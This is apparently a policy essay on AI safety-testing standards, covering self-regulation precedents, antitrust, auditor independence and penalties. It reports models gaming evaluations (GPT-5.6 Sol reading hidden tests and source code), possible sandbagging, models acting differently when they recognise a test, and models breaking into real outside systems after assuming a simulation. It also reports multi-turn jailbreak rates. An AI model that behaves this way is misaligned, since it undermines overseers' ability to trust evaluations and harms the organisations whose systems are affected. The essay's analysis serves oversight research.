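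The Council's article suggests separating the body's functions instead. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while developers would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. This division is sensible because writing definitions is relatively cheap and is where a company could gain most by influencing the result. It would not help with two other problems the article raises. A body with early access to every frontier model would be an extremely attractive target for foreign spies, and foreign governments may not accept standards from an organisation funded by American companies.

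### Two industries that tried to police themselves

Like the planned authority, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has little power over its members. The industry's American trade association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely, and they reported on their own progress. In the period that researchers have studied most closely, the association did not require outside verification of these reports or expel companies for falling short of the codes.

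King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They took the emissions that more than 3,600 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Emissions fell across the industry, but King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. If anything, members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can join for the reputation and do no more than before.

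Companies in this comparison chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways that the data don't show. In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar result on pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

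The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), where they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. If AI companies behave the same way, a weak authority might be quite effective at preventing agents from damaging their developers' own systems, but it would be less effective at preventing models from helping strangers make weapons.

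American nuclear operators founded a much stronger body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends weeks at each plant, watching people work and comparing what they do with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5 and shares the grades with the chief executives of all member companies, which embarrasses the heads of poor performers in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

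*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes what happened when this pressure wasn't enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board of directors, blaming the company's management, and the company's top executives soon left. The letter had force partly because the regulator had closed the plant and would decide when it could reopen.

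During INPO's first two decades, American reactors' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 88% in 2000. This measures reliability more than safety, though a plant that keeps breaking down is usually unsafe too. INPO was not the only reason for the improvement, since federal rules became stricter after Three Mile Island. Davis and Wolfram (2012) also found that selling reactors to competitive power companies and concentrating them among fewer owners raised operating performance by around 10%.

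INPO has also had serious failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the federal inspectors had caught the corrosion.

AI developers lack several of the conditions that helped INPO. A second bad accident could have closed every reactor in the country, so each operator had a strong interest in its neighbours' safety. The summer's incidents may be giving AI companies a similar interest in one another's safety, but if the government suspended one developer's model, its customers could switch to a rival. Most nuclear operators were also regional monopolies in INPO's early years, so they lost nothing by showing each other how they worked. OpenAI competes with Google and would be reluctant to let Google's engineers spend two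 weeks watching its training runs.

INPO is also a poor model for public reporting, because it keeps its evaluations confidential. Confidentiality may make operators more candid, and the public can still read the regulator's inspection reports. If an AI authority kept its evaluations secret with no regulator publishing inspection reports, outsiders would have almost nothing to check.

### Whether competitors may agree on safety

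American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The planned authority would, at least at first, be made up of competitors who make agreements with each other, so its antitrust risk depends on what they agree to do.

A shared test for biological risk that anyone can use is fairly safe legally. It helps buyers compare products and leaves each company free to decide when to launch. An agreement that nobody releases a model until it passes the test is riskier, since it can keep a rival's product off the market. An agreement to slow development, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for in September, would carry the most legal risk, because competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are acting much like a cartel.

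Safety is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. A developer that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous would have to explain why its case was different.

A second precedent bears on Gomez's complaint. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, feared that the National Fire Protection Association would approve plastic conduit in its model safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the plastic conduit lost 394 to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued one of the steel conduit makers, Allied Tube, and won $3.8 million, which the law tripled. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give Allied Tube immunity. If closed-model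 developers wrote a standard that kept open models out of the market without a good technical reason, they could face a similar suit.

How the authority is run could reduce this risk. A 2004 federal law limits the damages that a standards organisation may have to pay if it notifies the government of its work, and defines such organisations partly by their openness and balance of interests. The law protects the organisation and its staff, but not participating companies. FINRA has stronger protection because courts have generally held that the SEC's close supervision displaces antitrust law. By dropping federal oversight, the three companies therefore gave up this legal protection along with most of their power to discipline anyone.

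Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers can coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", meaning an effort to make it harder for newcomers to compete.

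Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable for a slowdown, which would protect the companies already ahead. It is less convincing for incident reports and criteria for auditors, because small developers would benefit from using the same documents. The suspicion is partly justified for Musk's suggestion that laboratories test each other's models before release. Rivals are among the few organisations with the skill to do this well, but they would also learn what their competitors were about to sell.

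Neither Congress nor the administration appears to have granted a waiver. The companies may not need one for the less risky parts of the plan. They could describe the authority's rules to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Such a letter wouldn't stop a competitor like Cohere from suing.

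## How gaps between stated and actual testing arise

The eight cases answer the six questions about testing standards as follows.

| Case | Models covered | What triggers a test | Required content | What the developer publishes | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge, 2023 | Those above the industry frontier (July) or the company's own best (September) | A major public release | Red-teaming in five areas, with no minimum time | A report on each significant release | Nobody | No penalty |
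| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Deployment, and training "as appropriate" | The company's own thresholds and tests | A safety framework | Nobody | No penalty |
| Government institutes | Those that developers agree to supply | An agreed test, often before release | The institute decides | No rule | The institute, for the model only | No penalty |
| Private evaluators | Those the developer offers | An invitation | The contract decides | Usually a report the developer has reviewed | The evaluator, within its access | Depends on the contract |
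| Customer contracts | The product the customer buys | A purchase, a renewal or a material change | A certificate or the buyer's own test | Evidence for the buyer | The buyer or an assessor | Suspension, termination or damages |
| EU AI Act and code | Those trained with over 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission adds | Points in development, release and material changes | State-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing | A report to the AI Office, sometimes a public summary | The AI Office | Fines, restriction or recall |
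| American state laws | Mainly large developers' frontier models | A new or substantially modified model | What the company's framework promises | The framework and a report | State authorities, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines |
| White House Accord and planned authority | "Frontier" models, undefined | Training and deployment, with no set time | Internal controls, with no named test | Nothing required | An auditor the company hires, and its board | No penalty so far |

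No row in the table contains a scoring rule or pass mark that binds every developer. A company can therefore meet a standard with a test that is too short, covers the wrong version of the model or measures the wrong thing.

### Short tests and outdated versions

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. That is a fair answer for benchmarks, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but a weaker one for red-teaming, where a specialist may need several days just to learn how a model responds. SecureBio had four days with Astra in September 2026, which suggests that outside testers still can't count on much more time.

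Competition makes it easy to justify a shorter test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in December 2024, in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, that a company without hard constraints can persuade itself that "we kind of need to cut it a little bit short" to stay in the race. His organisation does such testing, so he has an interest in longer tests. But the eight cases do contain almost no hard constraints on time; the closest is the European code's example of 20 business days.

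A test can also be long enough but cover a version of the model that customers never get. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release, so outsiders may receive a snapshot of unfinished work. In its comparison of late 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded four different arrangements:

- Anthropic gave UK AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. The testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and its staff tried to reproduce them on both the snapshots and the final version.
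- OpenAI gave testers early versions of GPT-5 and also the final candidates for launch.
- Google DeepMind's outside testers had their deepest access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 6 May, more than a month before the finished model came out.
- xAI said it had released the same version of Grok 4 that its final round of safety tests covered.

As described, xAI's arrangement is the best, but the only evidence for it is the company's survey answer. Anthropic's is a reasonable compromise if its staff carefully repeat the outsiders' most worrying tests, but then its own staff are doing the work it brought in outsiders to do.

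A test of an earlier version of a model can overstate or understate the danger, because the last weeks of training may add refusals or make the model better at hacking. Even the released version can behave very differently under different settings. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, attacked xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in long conversations and succeeded 88% of the time with the model's reasoning mode off and 43% with it on. If a report gave only the model's name, a customer could not tell which result applied to the product it had bought.

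### One set of runs, three results

A standard may name a test without saying how to score it. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR compares the model's successes and failures with the time skilled people need for each task to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which it would succeed half the time.

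GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

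| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest because each treats cheating differently. Suppose a model solves one long task honestly, fails another and cheats on two more. Its success rate is 25% if the cheats count as failures, 75% if they count as successes and 50% if they are left out, but the 50% is based on only two tasks. METR had this problem on a larger scale, because discarding the cheats left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

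Suppose a safety framework required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours. The best estimate is well below that threshold under METR's usual rule, but above it under either of the other two rules. A developer that chose the rule after seeing the results could avoid the safeguards without falsifying anything.

How to score a cheat depends on the purpose of the test. A customer who wants working software should count it as a failure. Someone worried about cyberattacks might count it as evidence of skill, since extracting hidden source code is roughly what an attacker does. METR had settled on its usual rule beforehand, which protects against choosing a convenient one later, but it still published all three results and said it did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

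METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but a reader who saw only "METR found the model below Critical" would not know that it rests partly on the developer's own evidence.

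Better disclosure would help. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the thresholds and grading logic as part of a system's compliance evidence, which auditors should be able to examine. In the post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) similarly wants evaluators to share enough about their methods for others to interpret the results and judge the test's limits. For a case like GPT-5.6 Sol, that would mean publishing the rule, the number of cheating attempts and the result under each plausible alternative.

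### Models that recognise a test

A well-scored test can still mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic found signs of it in 43% of its automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

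Anthropic gets these figures by examining what happens inside the model as well as what it writes. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and an AI judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. If the model became more careful in 43% of the audits, those audits make it look safer than it is. If it became more reckless because it thought nothing was real, they may make it look less safe than it is.

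Researchers can look for the effect by changing one feature of a scenario at a time and seeing whether the behaviour changes. UK AISI checked its findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, according to the Future of Life Institute. The method works only for features testers think to change.

Models' awareness of being tested also weakens tests of dangerous abilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, to improve its chances of release, to attract less monitoring, or because a person instructed it to. A low score on a biology test would then be poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

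*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases that year in which Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic recreated one of them as a simulation and ran two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, through it. Both took harmful actions much less often than the original model, Mythos 5, but still at rates the company found concerning. Each time they did, they had first stated that their environment was simulated.

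In the original incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the network was real. Even if these models would have stopped on a network they knew was real, a model that drops its restraint whenever it thinks nothing is at stake can do damage when it is wrong. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulated results apply to the real world.

METR takes some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR says a test shortly before release can't show which of these has happened, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

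### What single-prompt tests miss

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, sets out the company's recommendations for designing better tests. It covers what a model tends to do when someone asks for help, rather than specific capabilities.

A refusal is sometimes the wrong answer. A hospital's security team, for example, needs to ask how attacks work. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on a test of refusal rates, but it would turn away people in crisis without directing them to help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to measure both how often a model rejects harmless requests and how often it helps with harmful ones.

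Single-prompt tests also can't show what happens when a user works up to a harmful request gradually. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes an example from Anthropic. A user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but the conversation as a whole reveals an attempt to target vulnerable people.

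Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. A model with a 3% chance of slipping at each of ten messages would fail about 26% of conversations (1 − 0.97¹⁰) if the chances were independent. Real users adapt to the answers they get, so the true figure could be higher. Cisco found that Grok 4.1 Fast (without reasoning) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked strong on single prompts but were substantially easier to break over several turns.

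Results from longer conversations are harder to reproduce because the conversations unfold differently each time. There are also usually too many conversations for people to read, so developers use AI judges instead. Kumari notes that a judge may favour longer answers or models from its own developer. It may also pass an answer because the answer contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. Anthropic recommends checking the judges against human experts.

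Both kinds of test count as "safety evaluation" under most of the standards in the table. A developer that published a 97% refusal rate on single prompts could therefore truthfully say it had tested the model, but few readers would realise how much the figure left out.

### Auditors whom the audited company pays

Outside testing can correct a poor method only if the outsider is free to report what it finds. METR did its GPT-5.6 Sol work under a standard non-disclosure agreement, so it needed OpenAI's approval for the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

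The best evidence on what happens when companies control their auditors comes from industrial pollution in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there had had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

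The system's rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years. Auditors couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably hadn't taken them.

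The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
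- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the same agency took unannounced readings at a random sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare honesty under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80%. Pollution at the plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring better auditors.

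The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have separate, non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonus helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The diagnosis applies only partly to AI. There is no public evidence that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did, and several publish work that embarrasses the developers whose models they test. A central fund would solve less than it did in Gujarat for an evaluator like METR, which depends on developers for access, not fees. Assigning evaluators to developers would address that dependence more directly. This is difficult when there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations and perhaps a handful can test for biological risks, though a regulator could still choose among that handful.

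Repeat measurements seem the easiest part to copy. A developer could keep the exact model version, settings and transcripts, and a second team could rerun or rescore a random fifth of the tests. The two teams would first need to agree on a scoring rule. The error in a smoke reading can be measured, but METR got three very different answers from one set of runs.

None of the eight cases uses Gujarat's full system. The European Commission's power to appoint its own experts comes closest. Illinois and the White House Accord leave the developer to hire its own auditor, and California's upcoming rules for auditors restrict conflicts of interest without changing who pays. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even independent evaluators inside a company may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on its decisions.

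### When a penalty deters

A company thinking only of money has a reason to obey a testing rule when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it:

*p × F > G*

Here *p* is the chance that an authority detects and proves the breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains by skipping the test. The gain probably grows with a company's sales, because an earlier launch is worth more to a larger business. The table therefore compares each law's largest penalty with the revenue of two companies, one at California's threshold for a large developer and an imaginary one with revenue of $20 billion a year. It treats a euro as worth a dollar.

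| Law | Largest penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $3 million for a later violation | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% | 3% |

The comparison leaves out Illinois, whose main duties don't begin until 2028. The company with $20 billion in revenue takes in about $2.3 million an hour, so it would bring in enough to cover California's maximum penalty for one violation in about 26 minutes and the European maximum of $600 million in 11 days.

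Suppose that company could make an extra $10 million in profit by skipping a three-week test to launch early. A single Californian fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. The European maximum would deter it if the chance of detection were above 1.7% (10 ÷ 600). If California counted each of 30 days without a required safeguard as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to $30 million, which would deter the company if the chance of detection were above one in three. How the courts count violations could therefore matter more than the limit on each fine.

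These figures overstate the gains and penalties in some ways and understate them in others. An authority may impose much less than the maximum fine, and the company would have made part of the profit from launching three weeks early anyway. But skipping a test also avoids a bad test result, which might have delayed the launch for months. If the company is caught, customers can also cancel contracts, injured people can sue, and the Commission can take a model off the European market, which a large developer would probably fear more than any fine.

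Gujarat combined severe penalties with a low chance of detection. The state could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it punished violations surprisingly often when it had evidence. But the audits seldom gave it reliable evidence. Paying auditors more might not have solved this on its own. A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which Duflo and colleagues cite, found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

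With a 20% chance of detection, a penalty has to be more than five times the gain, or over $50 million in the example above. Legislators can raise the penalty. They can also raise the chance of detection by protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to keep test records and having some tests repeated without warning. Large fines give a company a stronger reason to conceal what it did, so they work best alongside these measures.

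### Breaches, loose wording, incapacity and disagreement

The deterrence calculation assumes that a company knows what a rule requires and chooses to break it. Wang and colleagues list this as a risk of voluntary measures, since a company can claim to take part without doing what the government recommended. No public evidence from the eight cases proves that a frontier developer knowingly faked a required test. This may be because none has done so, or because nobody has had enough access to find out. The remedy for a wilful breach is inspection followed by a penalty.

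Penalties don't help when a rule is loosely worded, because the company hasn't broken it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's current policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since the company can change it at any time. He thinks Anthropic will mostly do what it believes is right, but on his reading outsiders have to trust the company because they have no promise they could enforce. Separate legal documents can leave the same gap. Nathan Calvin of Encode, in a list of complaints reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive answered with his own list of sacrifices the company has made for safety, which is relevant to its motives but doesn't make the framework more binding.

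To remedy loose wording, Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit a company's role, so that a firm that mostly builds on other companies' models doesn't promise to protect weights it doesn't hold. But a test named in a precise rule can become useless within a year, so someone needs the authority to replace it.

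Sometimes a company tries to do what it said it would and can't. When Anthropic first searched for break-ins by its models, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found this set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

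Anthropic's July account was therefore incomplete, apparently without any intent to mislead. A fine would have been a poor remedy and might have discouraged the second search. More computing power, better tools and an outside request for the records helped. But money can't fix every gap in testing ability. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as tests move from single models to groups of agents. A law requiring accurate tests of such groups may be impossible to comply with for now.

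Gaps can also arise from honest disagreement, where both sides may be competent and sincere. OpenAI and the Midas Project read the same framework differently in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and two careful evaluators could score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating differently. In such cases, both sides need someone who can settle the question quickly, preferably before the model's release, and a published record of the reasoning. A regulator could do this by answering developers' written questions, as tax authorities do for taxpayers. Otherwise the company follows its own interpretation at launch, and a court may not review it until the model is obsolete.

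These causes can look identical from outside. A model report such as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be late because the company was hiding a bad result, the rule had no deadline, too few staff were available to write the report, or the company sincerely thought an experimental release didn't require one. Dated internal records would usually show which, and this is a practical reason to give them to auditors before anyone decides on a punishment.

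### Useful testing that nobody reports

A gap can also arise when a company does valuable testing that no standard requires and doesn't report it. Such work is hard to document, but outsiders sometimes see part of it. For example, OpenAI monitors how its own staff use its models and shared several incidents from that monitoring with METR, which saw both the monitoring and the sharing as good signs about OpenAI's safety practices. A normal model report might not have mentioned either.

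Companies sometimes withhold information because it belongs to a government or another company. But Wang and colleagues think companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

The incentives may be less favourable than that suggests. Suppose two developers have equally safe models. One reports that attackers succeed with 3% of single prompts. The other reports the same figure and adds that they succeed in 25% of long conversations. The second developer gives its customers much better information, but its model looks about eight times as dangerous in a headline. California also penalises companies for breaking commitments in their frameworks, which gives them another reason to leave extra tests out.

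If every developer had to report both kinds of result, the more open company would no longer look worse for having tested more. A regulator could also accept extra tests without treating them as a promise to run them again, while still punishing false statements about the results.
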